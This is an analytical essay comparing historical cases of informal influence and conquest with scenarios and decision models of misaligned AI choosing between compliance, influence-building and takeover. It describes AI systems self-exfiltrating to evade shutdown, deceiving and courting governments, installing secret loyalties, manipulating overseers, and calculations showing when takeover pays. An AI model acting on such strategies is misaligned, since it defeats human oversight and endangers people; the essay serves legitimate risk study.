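A country can benefit from installing a foreign ruler even if that ruler is later violently overthrown. The shah of Iran regained power in a US-backed coup in 1953 and held it until the revolution of 1979. The United States had a close ally for about 25 years, then a bitter enemy for even longer. Whether the coup was worthwhile depends on how heavily American officials in 1953 discounted the distant future, and few of them would still be in office by 1979.

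O'Rourke's results on cooperation seem to conflict with the trade study. She finds that successfully installed governments were no more likely than others to vote with the United States, adopt a similar foreign policy or increase their trade with it. Berger and colleagues also count leaders whom the CIA only propped up, but this can't explain the difference, because their estimate is almost the same for installed leaders alone. They find the effect only in American sales, so a measure that also included what the United States bought could easily miss it. A government could also buy American boots for its army while voting as it likes at the United Nations, in which case influence over its purchases would be weak evidence of influence over its policy.

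Denison adds cases in which trade and investment suffered. After American troops occupied the Dominican Republic in 1916, an insurgency in the sugar districts made foreign companies cut back or close. After the intervention in Haiti in 1994, no American firm invested there for eight years.

In October 2025 Downes and O'Rourke warned that an attempt to overthrow Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela would probably end badly, but it has gone well for the United States so far. American forces captured him in January 2026 without losing anyone, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. According to *Iran may be a turning point for US regime change objectives*, an analysis by the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, she restored relations with Washington and began reforms that benefit American interests. Because the United States left most of Maduro's government in place, it avoided the collapse of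 the army that Downes blames for many insurgencies. Less than a year of cooperation is too short to count against his findings, since installed leaders often fall much later.

### Borrowing costs under rule and under threat

Government bond prices are a good candidate for comparing formal rule with informal influence. Both should affect how likely lenders think a government is to repay, and bond prices reflect that judgment.

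In *The Empire Effect* (2006), Niall Ferguson and Moritz Schularick studied what governments paid to borrow in London between 1880 and 1913. After allowing for differences in debt, trade and currency policy, they found that British colonies paid about one percentage point less than independent countries. The discount was about 1.75 points for the poorer colonies in Africa and Asia. A colony could hardly default without London's consent, and from 1900 British law let trustees invest in many colonial bonds, which widened the market for them. The discount is direct evidence for Frieden's view that colonial rule made promises to investors more believable.

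Olivier Accominotti, Marc Flandreau and Riad Rezzik objected in 2011 that investors priced colonial and sovereign debt by different rules, studying an independent country's budget but relying mostly on Britain when they lent to a colony. If so, a regression that pools the two groups can't show how much a particular country would have saved by becoming a colony. The objection weakens the estimate more than the underlying point, because lenders who ignored a colony's budget must have thought British rule protected them.

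The United States produced a similar effect in the Caribbean without annexing anything. In December 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States would intervene in Latin American countries that failed to keep order or pay their debts, a policy known as the Roosevelt Corollary. The next year Americans began to collect the Dominican Republic's customs duties, sending 55 percent to its creditors and leaving the rest to its government. Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier, in *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary* (2005), found that the average price of the affected countries' government bonds rose by 74 percent in response to the announcement and the actions that made it credible.

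Both results can be expressed as changes in the price of a bond. A bond that pays £5 a year for ever costs £100 when investors want a return of 5 percent and £125 when they want 4 percent, so a discount of one point raises the price by a quarter. A rise of 74 percent would take a bond with the same payments from £50 to £87 and cut its yield from 10 percent to about 5.7 percent. The threat therefore raised prices more than colonial rule did, but mainly because the governments it affected had worse credit to begin with. Several of the Caribbean governments were in default, whereas Ferguson and Schularick's discount is an average over colonies of every kind.

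Bondholders in the Caribbean therefore got much of what annexation would have given them, and at first the United States did not have to govern anyone. But the threat worked because investors believed the United States would carry it out. Over the next twelve years, the United States occupied Nicaragua, Haiti and the Dominican Republic. As in Fearon's model, part of the return to influence came from the ability to take over.

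### When conquest pays

Shortly before the First World War, the journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest no longer paid. He thought modern wealth consisted of credit, contracts and skilled work, and that an army that seized it would destroy it. Peter Liberman tested this idea in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) by studying the German occupations of western Europe in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Japan's empire in Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

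Liberman found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from industrial societies. These societies produce far more than their people need to survive, so there is more to take. Railways, telephones and police files help an occupier watch the population. City-dwellers depend on wages and ration cards, so they cannot hold out for long in the hills. Most people may want the occupier gone, but each has good reason to let someone else take the risk of resisting.

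From 1940, France paid Germany 400 million francs a day for the supposed costs of its own occupation, far more than the garrison needed. Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimated that these payments took more than a third of French output in both 1941 and 1942. The money came through French officials, who kept collecting taxes for a French government at Vichy. Germany thus exploited the country it had conquered partly through a collaborating elite.

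More restrained occupiers did worse. When French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in January 1923 to collect coal that Germany owed, miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and the occupation brought in little for months. The resistance collapsed that autumn along with the German currency, and the mine owners agreed to deliver coal. The Soviet Union extracted heavily from Eastern Europe after 1945 but by the 1970s was subsidising several of its satellites with cheap oil.

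These cases refute the claim that industrial wealth can't survive seizure. They also count against any simple reading of Frieden's argument that factories are harder to exploit than mines. But Liberman measured what conquerors took once they were in control, and a full account must also include their losses in the war. Germany took an enormous amount from France and still ended the war in ruins. Stephen Brooks added in 1999 that production had since spread across borders, so a conqueror who seizes one country may now hold only part of a supply chain and lose access to the rest.

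Conquest made more economic sense before industrialization. Azar Gat, in *War in Human Civilization* (2006), explains that for most of history, population growth absorbed almost every improvement in production, so output per person barely rose. Wealth consisted mainly of land and the people who worked it. A ruler who spent the treasury on an army could acquire a neighbour's fields and taxpayers in a season, whereas spending it on canals might bring a modest gain decades later.

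An economy that grows by 0.1 percent a year takes about 700 years to double, while one that grows by 2 percent takes 35. A ruler of the slower-growing economy could double the kingdom's revenue within a lifetime only by taking someone else's. Rome, for example, defeated Macedon and seized its royal treasury, then in 167 BC stopped collecting direct tax from its citizens in Italy for more than a century.

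Gat's argument concerns what the winner gains. The winner took the loser's fields and taxpayers, but the fighting destroyed some of them, so war still made the two sides together poorer. It was worth starting only for a ruler with a good chance of winning. The argument helps explain why Bengal's land tax tempted the East India Company in 1765.

### Who gained and who paid

The most thorough attempt to measure the British Empire's financial costs and returns is *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), in which Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback examined the finances of several hundred companies from 1860 to 1912. Firms operating in the empire earned more than firms at home until about 1885, and somewhat less after that. British taxpayers paid much more for defence than people in the self-governing colonies, though the same navy protected both.

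Davis and Huttenback concluded that the British as a whole did not profit from the empire, but some of them did. Share registers showed that landowners, financiers and other wealthy Londoners invested most eagerly in imperial companies, while provincial businessmen preferred domestic firms. Because the middle classes paid a large part of the taxes, the empire moved money from them to rich investors, who were also better represented in Parliament.

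Avner Offer replied in 1993 that the defence burden looks less unusual as a share of income, because Britain was richer than its rivals. Even without colonies, Britain would have needed a large navy to protect its food supply and trade. Both points reduce the defence cost attributable to the empire, but they don't remove the difference between investors and taxpayers.

Covert intervention divided gains and costs in the same way. According to Berger and colleagues, Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu (2011) followed the share prices of American companies that stood to gain from coups in Iran, Guatemala, Cuba and Chile. Prices rose soon after officials secretly authorised the plans, and by more than they rose after the coups themselves. Investors with inside knowledge were evidently buying. They could sell at a profit before the operation began, whatever its outcome, while American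 taxpayers paid for the operation.

People in the target countries suffered much more. If their governments bought uncompetitive American goods, local taxpayers bore the extra cost. Formal empire could have a similar effect even after it ended. A 1990 study by Alexander Yeats, which Berger and colleagues cite, found that former colonies in Africa paid 20 to 30 percent more for steel when they bought it from their old ruler. The violence was far worse than these financial losses. Denison's paper for the Cato Institute reports from O'Rourke's data that a civil war broke out within ten years of about 40 percent of covert operations, and that the government carried out a mass killing within ten years of more than 55 percent. Some of these countries were already heading for violence, but O'Rourke finds that the targets of regime change were more likely to suffer it than other states.

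A country's overall profit or loss is therefore a poor guide to which method it will choose. Suppose a takeover brings in 60 and costs 100, and a single company receives all the income but pays only 10 of the cost. The country as a whole loses 40, but the company gains 50 and so has reason to lobby for the takeover. People who expect to pay for the garrison have reason to oppose it, as the East India Company's directors did until Clive forecast a surplus from Bengal.

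## Arguments and scenarios for AI influence without a takeover

No AI system has yet been in a position to overthrow a government, so claims about whether one would choose influence over takeover can't be checked against records, the way claims about the East India Company can be checked against its letters and accounts. The case that AI would choose influence therefore rests on general arguments and invented scenarios. A scenario can show that a route to power is coherent, but a long one will rarely come true as written. If it needs six steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening, all six will happen about a quarter of the time. Most of these arguments and scenarios depend heavily on one step, which is the one that most needs testing.

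### Systems that gain influence by being useful

Much of the later discussion goes back to *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Christiano (2019). Christiano doubted that catastrophe would come from one malicious system taking its creators by surprise, and described two slower ways people could lose control.

In the first scenario, no system seeks power. Developers train AI by trial and error, which works best for goals they can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to get Bob to vote for Alice than to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Police forces using such systems would get better at reducing complaints, perhaps by hiding their failures. Investors would keep directing their money while advisers manipulated them into believing their decisions had some effect.

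In the second scenario, some systems do seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence would score well because doing its job well would get it more responsibility. If developers then favour systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems would begin by earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, they would stop cooperating, most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. There might be no visible break. For example, a general might one day give an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

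In this scenario, AI systems gain influence as preparation for takeover. The argument depends on how often training produces systems that seek influence, which Christiano did not know. Such systems might be common, because many different goals would make influence useful, while the developers' intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to pretend to.

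Carl Shulman, a researcher, objected in a comment on *What failure looks like* that it would leave readers picturing a future without robot armies. Shulman argued that any army that mattered by then would be automated, so AI systems with enough influence would end up controlling or building one. This is an important difference from the historical cases, since British influence over Argentina never included command of the Argentine army. An AI that ran a country's weapons as well as advising its ministers would be much closer to a takeover.

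### Spreading values a little

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions whether an AI with unusual values would hide them until it could take over. Human tastes change all the time, and an AI that talks to billions of people could nudge them. Grace imagines an AI that wants more red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a striped logo for a cause that was likely to spread, or coin a slang word for things near stripes. Grace guesses that nudging tastes would usually work better than staying silent and hoping for total power later, at least for an agent between an ordinary person and a world conqueror in power.

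Grace also doubts that total control is worth disproportionately more than partial control. Controlling 1 percent of the world today might be worth about 1 percent of the future on average, since the share could vanish but could also grow to total control. A secure 1 percent share would then be worth ten times as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of total control, which is worth 0.1 percent of the future. But if the share shrinks by 5 percent a year, it falls below 0.1 percent after 45 years, making the chance of total control worth more.

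The argument therefore depends on whether the AI can keep the influence it gains. A person who blogs about stripes can carry on blogging, but a company that noticed its chatbot promoting stripes would retrain it. The slogans might survive, but the chatbot would no longer promote them. Some of Grace's critics concluded that misaligned systems would tend to end up with either almost no power or a great deal, because people would correct any system that behaved strangely in the open before it was strong enough to resist.

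Retraining also complicates Grace's most hopeful prediction, that AI systems pursuing odd values in public would be easier to notice than systems lying in wait. This should be true of the first such systems, but each round of training against unwanted persuasion removes the cases developers can see and may leave systems that persuade more subtly. An AI could also build an audience in public now and use the audience's money and trust for a takeover later.

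Grace did not mean the argument only to reassure. If AI systems find it easier to change human values than to seize power, they might change those values a great deal before anyone expects a takeover to be possible. Some of the changes would be harmless, like the stripes, but at worst people could lose most of what they now care about while still making every decision themselves.

### Getting rich instead of taking over

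Matthew Barnett, of the AI training company Mechanize, argues that an AI with unusual goals could pursue them by earning money. A capable system could sell its work, own property and spend the income on whatever it wanted. A takeover attempt might fail and leave it with nothing, each additional ally would make exposure more likely, and fighting would destroy things the AI could have used. Barnett adds that every generation of AI will become obsolete, so each has some reason to uphold a norm against robbing the obsolete, including humans.

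Barnett applies this even to a very unequal world. Suppose AI systems have acquired 99.999 percent of all wealth through trade. They would gain so little by stealing the last 0.001 percent that even a small cost would deter them. Similarly, the rest of the world could rob any small town today, but it would have to organise the robbery and fight the residents for little gain. Barnett accepts that an AI would attempt a takeover if trade were costly and takeover nearly free. He has also estimated that, if AI transforms the economy this century, there is around a 5 percent chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction.

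The argument holds only if an AI would lose more from theft than it would gain, and critics dispute both the losses and the gains. An AI that removed humanity would gain people's money and also the material they live on top of, which it could turn into computers or power stations. Even at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, housing everyone would take about 4 or 5 percent of the world's land, and farming now uses roughly 44 percent of habitable land. Barnett answers that dismantling the Earth is a very distant prospect in economic terms, and that people would only need to be rich enough to pay for a habitable place.

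The critics also think Barnett overlooks the risk of leaving humans alone. The AI may have underestimated what humans still control, and they could use a small share of resources to win back a larger one. The nawab Mir Qasim did something like this when he built a new army under the East India Company's influence. An estimate of what the last 0.001 percent of resources is worth would leave out this danger. However, removing humans is also dangerous while factories and power stations need them, or while rival AI systems might intervene. The objection is therefore weak if the AI still depends on people and much stronger if it doesn't.

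An AI's attitude to risk also affects whether it would accept a deal instead of attempting a takeover. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would refuse any deal that gave it less than half the universe. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* likewise expects that powerful AIs that always value having more resources will ignore modest offers and try to take over.

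Lawful conduct also doesn't guarantee people's safety. A critic gave Barnett the example of AI systems that bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then build self-replicating factories across the ocean floor until the seas boil. Only the bribes are illegal. Barnett's argument is about whether an AI would use force, but an AI that had bribed the legislature might not need force.

### Winning over governments first

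*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an AI that courts governments because it is too weak to overthrow them. In the scenario, which is set in 2027, Agent-4 is the leading system of a fictional American company called OpenBrain and has developed goals of its own. Expecting its developers to find out, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The American government has Agent-4 and a rival company's AI test each other, concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The Chinese company that received the stolen copy then decides to freeze it, but before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 sends more copies of itself to crypto-mining farms and cloud providers around the world.

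Agent-4 sees two ways to get what it wants. One is to disempower or kill everyone, which it can't yet do, and the other is to bargain with humans for a share of future resources. Gaining influence over governments helps with both. It leaks itself onto the internet so that any country with enough computers can run it, then contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers them the technology they need to keep up. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust the United States even less.

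These leaders resemble collaborating elites because they would keep their offices, gain a powerful patron, and each have something to lose by cutting the connection. The scenario depends on them agreeing to host a system that official tests found suspect. A government that feared falling permanently behind might well take that risk. But hosting Agent-4 gives it lasting influence only if the hosts can't change its goals, and the scenario assumes it has perfected ways to prevent this. Without that assumption, a cautious government could take the technology and retrain the AI.

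Agent-4 has not yet had to choose between a takeover and a settlement. It would recruit the same governments for either, so an outside observer could not tell from its conduct which one it was preparing for.

### A chief executive behind the president

In a 2025 scenario by Alex Kastner, the one seeking power is a human, the chief executive of OpenBrain. He fears that the government will push him aside once it understands what AI can do. He has access to an unmonitored AI that never refuses a request, and he persuades a few compliant employees to grant him the remaining permissions. Copies of the AI then retrain the company's systems to be secretly loyal to him, and those systems make their successors loyal to him too.

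The government does step in, creating an oversight committee and taking away the chief executive's special access. But the committee relies on the AI for advice, and the AI talks its more ambitious members out of seizing power for themselves. It also successfully lobbies the government to close rival projects. Later versions of the AI write speeches for everyone in politics, but write slightly better ones for the chief executive's allies. They also adjust what people see on social media. A friendly president appoints the chief executive as a special adviser, and eventually foreign diplomats settle matters with him before a ceremonial meeting with the president.

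The president and Congress keep their formal authority, much as the khedive did under Lord Cromer. In an earlier draft, the chief executive staged a military coup. Kastner dropped the coup after deciding that an AI capable of defeating the army could probably manage something quieter, and that even a successful coup would cause needless turmoil. Of these scenarios, this is the clearest case of an actor choosing influence when it could take over.

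The plot requires developers who can reliably give an AI a goal but can't reliably find out what goal it has, and Kastner acknowledges the tension between these assumptions. It also requires subtle political manipulation to work, which is the harder step. One critic doubted that slightly biased media and quiet sabotage could multiply the chief executive's odds by more than about ten, which would raise a 1 percent chance to only about 9 percent. The critic also doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Beijing candidate into office without the losers noticing. Kastner replied that millions of coordinated copies of the AI, each well informed about the people it advised, could do far more, especially for a man who was already powerful. The critic conceded this for an AI vastly better than any human at politics, so the scenario depends on how soon such an AI exists and how much political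 skill can achieve.

Members of the AI Futures Project, where Kastner developed the scenario, put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. Kastner notes that if the AI planned to discard the chief executive later, the situation would look almost identical from outside, because the AI would still flatter him, promote him and remove his rivals. He might believe he was the one exercising influence while acting as the AI's collaborator.

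### Coups that need few supporters

AI could also make an open seizure of power easier. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A leader with obedient AI systems to replace these people would no longer need their support. A leader might also build secret loyalties into military systems, as in Kastner's scenario, or restrict the best AI for weapons design, hacking and strategy to a small circle. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might then be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units did not intervene.

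One of the main reasons empires relied on local people was a shortage of officials. An AI workforce could supply the officials, tax collectors and police. Governing directly would then cost less, which would reduce the advantage of leaving someone else formally in charge. This argument assumes that AI is far more capable than it is today and is widely deployed in governments and armies.

Forethought thinks precautions could greatly reduce the danger. It recommends that independent teams audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, that several groups have access to the most capable systems, and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. With several suppliers, a leader would again depend somewhat on the cooperation of systems that someone else had built. These measures would also help against an AI acting for itself.

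### Losing influence to no one in particular

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose their influence without any AI seeking it. Economies and governments have served people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, each company has a reason to replace people, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its voters. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on lobbying and changing public attitudes, which weakens the laws that might have protected human jobs.

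The result can happen without anyone wanting it, as with the merchants who lent to the port. The hard part is explaining why people who could see it happening would not stop it.

Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, thinks some people would stop gradual disempowerment. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if it earns wages, governments can tax them. Most people might lose their influence, but a few owners, executives and officials would keep theirs. Davidson doubts that a few dozen such people would compete until they had all lost control, especially if truthful AI advisers could warn them. On this view, the process ends in rule by a small group unless the AI is misaligned, in which case the danger is the familiar one of misaligned AI. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either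 of those outcomes.

Davidson then tries to build a better version and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty leading companies in several rival blocs sell AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. People get used to their systems using some resources on worthless projects, and they prefer systems that don't mention the long-term losses. Those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. The powerful few fail to coordinate because they no longer want to hear that they should.

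In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse and almost none that improve them, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects strikes, protest movements and new political divisions, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. Fear of advanced AI might change politics enough to stop its development before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

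This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence. Jedlička's main historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of both were often short-lived. Hollywood's writers got further when they demanded rules on AI in 2023, partly because the studios still needed them. Strikes lose their force once AI can do the strikers' work, as Forethought warns in discussing coups. Resistance would therefore have to come early, when the harm was still small and many people were benefiting.

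A single AI with good intentions could cause the same loss. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even an agent that correctly aims at human welfare has a reason to manage people's power to overrule it, because an override would interfere with whatever it was trying to do. People would formally keep their veto but rarely succeed in using it.

### The case for expecting an overt takeover

Those who expect a takeover can point to conquests that looked impossible beforehand. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec empire by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with around a thousand Portuguese troops, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies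 who sometimes had more cannon. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with moderately better technology and diplomacy can occasionally defeat a much larger one, even while quarrelling with its own side. An AI might therefore be able to take over without godlike technology.

Disease is the obvious alternative explanation for the Spanish conquests, since epidemics struck both the Aztecs and the Incas. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat limiting the lesson to times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading more history. He also notes that plague played no part in Afonso's success. A bigger problem is that these cases were selected for their success, while other attempts by similar men failed. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived.

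The conquests also relied on influence at nearly every stage. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital through him. In the final assault, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Pizarro gave orders through a captive emperor and, after killing him, ruled through a puppet who eventually rebelled. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might similarly look like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

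Cortés was also unusually willing to gamble. His expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba had sent Narváez to arrest him, so he could not have settled down to trade peacefully. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it is in a similar position, because if it tried to take over and failed, it would lose little that it was not about to lose anyway. The threat of retraining is a better argument for expecting early takeover attempts than the conquistadors' success rate.

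Kokotajlo also replied directly to Grace. He thought partial value takeover was a good concept but would change little, because AI was likely to advance too quickly. His median forecast for superintelligence was then 2027. He could imagine a weaker system with millions of impressionable customers trying to spread its values, but he expected people to catch it and treat it as a warning. He thought any AI that could survive on its own could probably also speed up AI research dramatically, so a leading company would soon have something much more powerful. In its 2026 scenario, the AI Futures Project said that 2027 was not its median forecast for superhuman AI, though it remained a leading possibility, and that it still thought a rapid takeoff was highly plausible.

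The speed of progress matters more here than the date. Changing a society's tastes or accumulating a fortune takes years, so an AI that expects a more powerful successor within months has little use for either. It would gain more by influencing what that successor is like. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4's first aim is to steer OpenBrain's research so that later systems share its goals, which it can attempt while its developers remain formally in charge. Rapid progress therefore weakens Grace's and Barnett's arguments about influence over society but makes influence inside an AI company more valuable.

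## Models of when an AI would comply, build influence or seize control

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 recruits governments without yet having to choose between a takeover and a settlement. Such a system's choice would depend on what it wants, what it could get without a takeover, and what it would lose if a takeover failed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts these considerations in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*.

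### Takeover and the best alternative

For simplicity, Carlsmith assumes an AI that chooses roughly by expected value. Takeover can be a rational choice only if the AI can make plans and stick to them, and its search for plans includes takeover. The AI must also care about an outcome far enough in the future for takeover to help. For example, if takeover would take a week, it would not help an AI whose goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes.

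An AI that meets these conditions compares its favourite takeover plan with its favourite plan that stops short of takeover, which Carlsmith calls the "best benign alternative". The result depends on five things:

- how satisfied the AI would be with the alternative
- how much it would value the world it had taken over
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
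- how likely the attempt is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be by its own standards.

How much an AI would value the world after a takeover depends on which kinds of takeover are available to it. Someone who would accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift might not want it if they could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. The AI's other motives also matter. A person who wanted to spend the week with family and also to make one paperclip could make the paperclip more certain by taking over the world, but would have to leave home for a month to do it.

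Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk could skip most of this because they assumed an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure. If it objects to lying, it can probably find a way to take over without doing anything it considers lying. Even a slight preference for being in control is then enough to motivate a takeover. But suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, the alternative at 99 and a failed takeover at 0. It would attempt a takeover that was certain to succeed, but not one with a 95 percent chance of success.

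A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that the alternative to takeover would be worth almost nothing to such an AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and promises to share the future with it would not work. If the alternative is worth 2 instead of 99, even a 3 percent chance of successful takeover is enough to justify an attempt. Carlsmith's later essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* discusses "rewarding cooperation", which means making the AI's best cooperative option more attractive.

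Informal influence could fall on either side of this comparison, depending on how the options are defined. Carlsmith first defined the "benign" alternative as any plan short of takeover, which could include manipulating the operators for years. In a version from February 2025, Carlsmith compares the AI's best "rogue" option with its best non-rogue option. Any attempt to gain power in problematic and unintended ways counts as rogue, so this manipulation would too. Treating influence as a separate option helps show when an AI would prefer it to takeover.

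### What each option is worth

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives the choice a simple mathematical form. An AI earns a reward r at every step while it is running, and values each step's reward at a fraction γ, the discount factor, of the reward one step earlier. If it complies, people may shut it down for good at any step, with probability p. If it takes over, it pays a one-time cost C and earns nothing in that step, but nobody can ever shut it down. The two options are worth

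V(comply) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

V(take over) = γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 percent per step, compliance is worth 1/0.0199, or 50.25. A takeover with no cost, which Saklakov assumes always succeeds, is worth 99. The AI therefore does better by taking over if the cost is below 48.75, or almost 49 steps' reward. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10 percent per step, would take over only if the cost were no more than 3.74. At a discount factor of 0.5, the AI would not take over even at zero cost and with a 50 percent risk of shutdown at every step.

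Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by taking over, peace cannot last, because people who understood its incentives would shut it down first. An aligned AI never takes over in this model by definition, because Saklakov represents alignment as a penalty for takeover larger than any possible gain. The bleak conclusion about misaligned AI depends heavily on the model giving the AI only two options and guaranteeing that one of them works.

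An extension that is not in Saklakov's paper adds influence as a third option. Suppose the AI spends 5 percent of its reward on winning over the people who decide whether to shut it down, and this cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent per step. Influence is then worth

0.95 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.998) ≈ 79.3.

Suppose also that a takeover attempt uses no resources but can fail, and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. If the AI could only comply or take over, it would make the attempt when its chance of success was above 50.25/99, or about 0.51. If it could also build influence, it would need a chance above 79.3/99, or about 0.80. The numbers are invented, but any third option that the AI values more than compliance will raise the chance of success it needs.

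An AI that can gain influence is therefore less likely to attempt a takeover, but it has a strong reason to manipulate people. In this example, it would give up as much as 40 percent of its reward for the same reduction in risk. It would have much less to gain from influence if people rarely shut down AI systems that complied. At a risk of 0.1 percent per step, compliance is worth about 91, and even influence that removed the risk would be worth only 95 after subtracting the reward given up to gain it. But people who rarely shut down AI systems will also leave some misaligned ones running.

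In Saklakov's model, the AI takes over immediately or never, because waiting changes neither its chances of success nor its costs. Building influence could change both. Suppose the AI in the extended example has a 50 percent chance of success now and would have a 95 percent chance after fifty steps of building influence. Attempting a takeover now is worth 49.5, and building influence without ever attempting one is worth 79.3. Building influence for fifty steps and then attempting a takeover is worth about 87, so the AI does best by building influence first.

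### Appetite for resources and risk

The calculation so far assumes that takeover brings the AI only safety, but it might also bring many more resources. If the AI's reward were ten times as high after a takeover, success would be worth 990, and the AI would prefer takeover to influence if its chance of success were above about 8 percent. However, the reward may not rise in proportion to the resources.

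| Reward from ten times the resources | Value of a successful takeover | Chance needed to beat compliance | Chance needed to beat influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher | 99 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| About 3.2 times as high | 313 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 10 times as high | 990 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 100 times as high | 9,900 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

An AI that wants only to keep one laboratory running belongs in the first row, because it has no use for a second laboratory. One that wants as many laboratories as possible belongs in the third row. An AI in the last row places little value on any outcome short of near-total control.

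In models based on expected value, how reward rises with resources also determines whether the AI prefers to gamble with them. An AI in the second row prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, while an AI in the last row prefers the gamble. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton includes risk-seeking and spite among the preferences that make conflict more likely. A spiteful AI enjoys its opponent's losses, so it minds its own less. Clifton suggests that training might produce spite by rewarding systems for beating their opponents instead of for doing well.

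These thresholds also depend on how much the AI can gain through influence. In the table, influence makes the AI safer but no richer. An AI that earned a fortune through lawful trade, as Barnett imagines, might triple its reward without a takeover. It would then need about a 24 percent chance of success, instead of 8 percent, to justify risking a takeover for a tenfold reward. Failure could also be worse than nothing if people might respond by destroying something the AI cared about. If a failed attempt is worth −50, the chance of success needed to beat influence in the first row rises from 0.80 to about 0.87.

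Nobody knows which row would describe a future AI system, so these figures can't predict what one would do. But the threshold is a hundred times higher in the first row than in the last, so what an AI wants may matter more than a modest change in its chance of success.

### Why a bargain might fail

People could try to make a deal with an AI before it attempts anything. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and concludes that people and these systems would be unusually likely to fail to reach a deal that both preferred to war.

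People and an AI may disagree about who would win a war between them. Benchmark scores do not translate into a chance of military victory, there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and biological and chemical weapons might not affect an AI. Goldstein also expects some officials to think AI cannot put up real resistance, and so to be certain of winning. They might then demand more than an AI would concede.

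The balance of power may also change too quickly for promises to hold, because AI systems can improve in sudden jumps. Negotiations would probably cover an off-switch and the AI's right to improve itself, which are both sources of power. An AI would weaken its position in every later negotiation by accepting an off-switch, as people would by allowing it some self-improvement. This makes compromise on either as hard as it was over the Finnish islands in 1939.

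Goldstein expects a war of this kind to be hard to limit once it starts. Human enemies have often stopped at a conspicuous line, such as a coast, or held back from using nuclear weapons, because each side expected the other to recognise the same limit. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to spare them.

Clifton points out that advanced AI systems might be better than governments at making believable promises. They could let another party inspect copies of them, or build a successor designed to carry out a treaty. But AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do either. More believable promises also don't help if each party has firmly committed to insisting on terms the other will refuse.

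Goldstein's argument applies best to an open dispute. An AI can gain influence without a treaty, and a company that doesn't know its AI has different aims will neither negotiate with it nor attack it. Poor information about an AI could therefore cause a war if both sides already saw each other as rivals, but it would help the AI gain influence if people did not see it as a rival.

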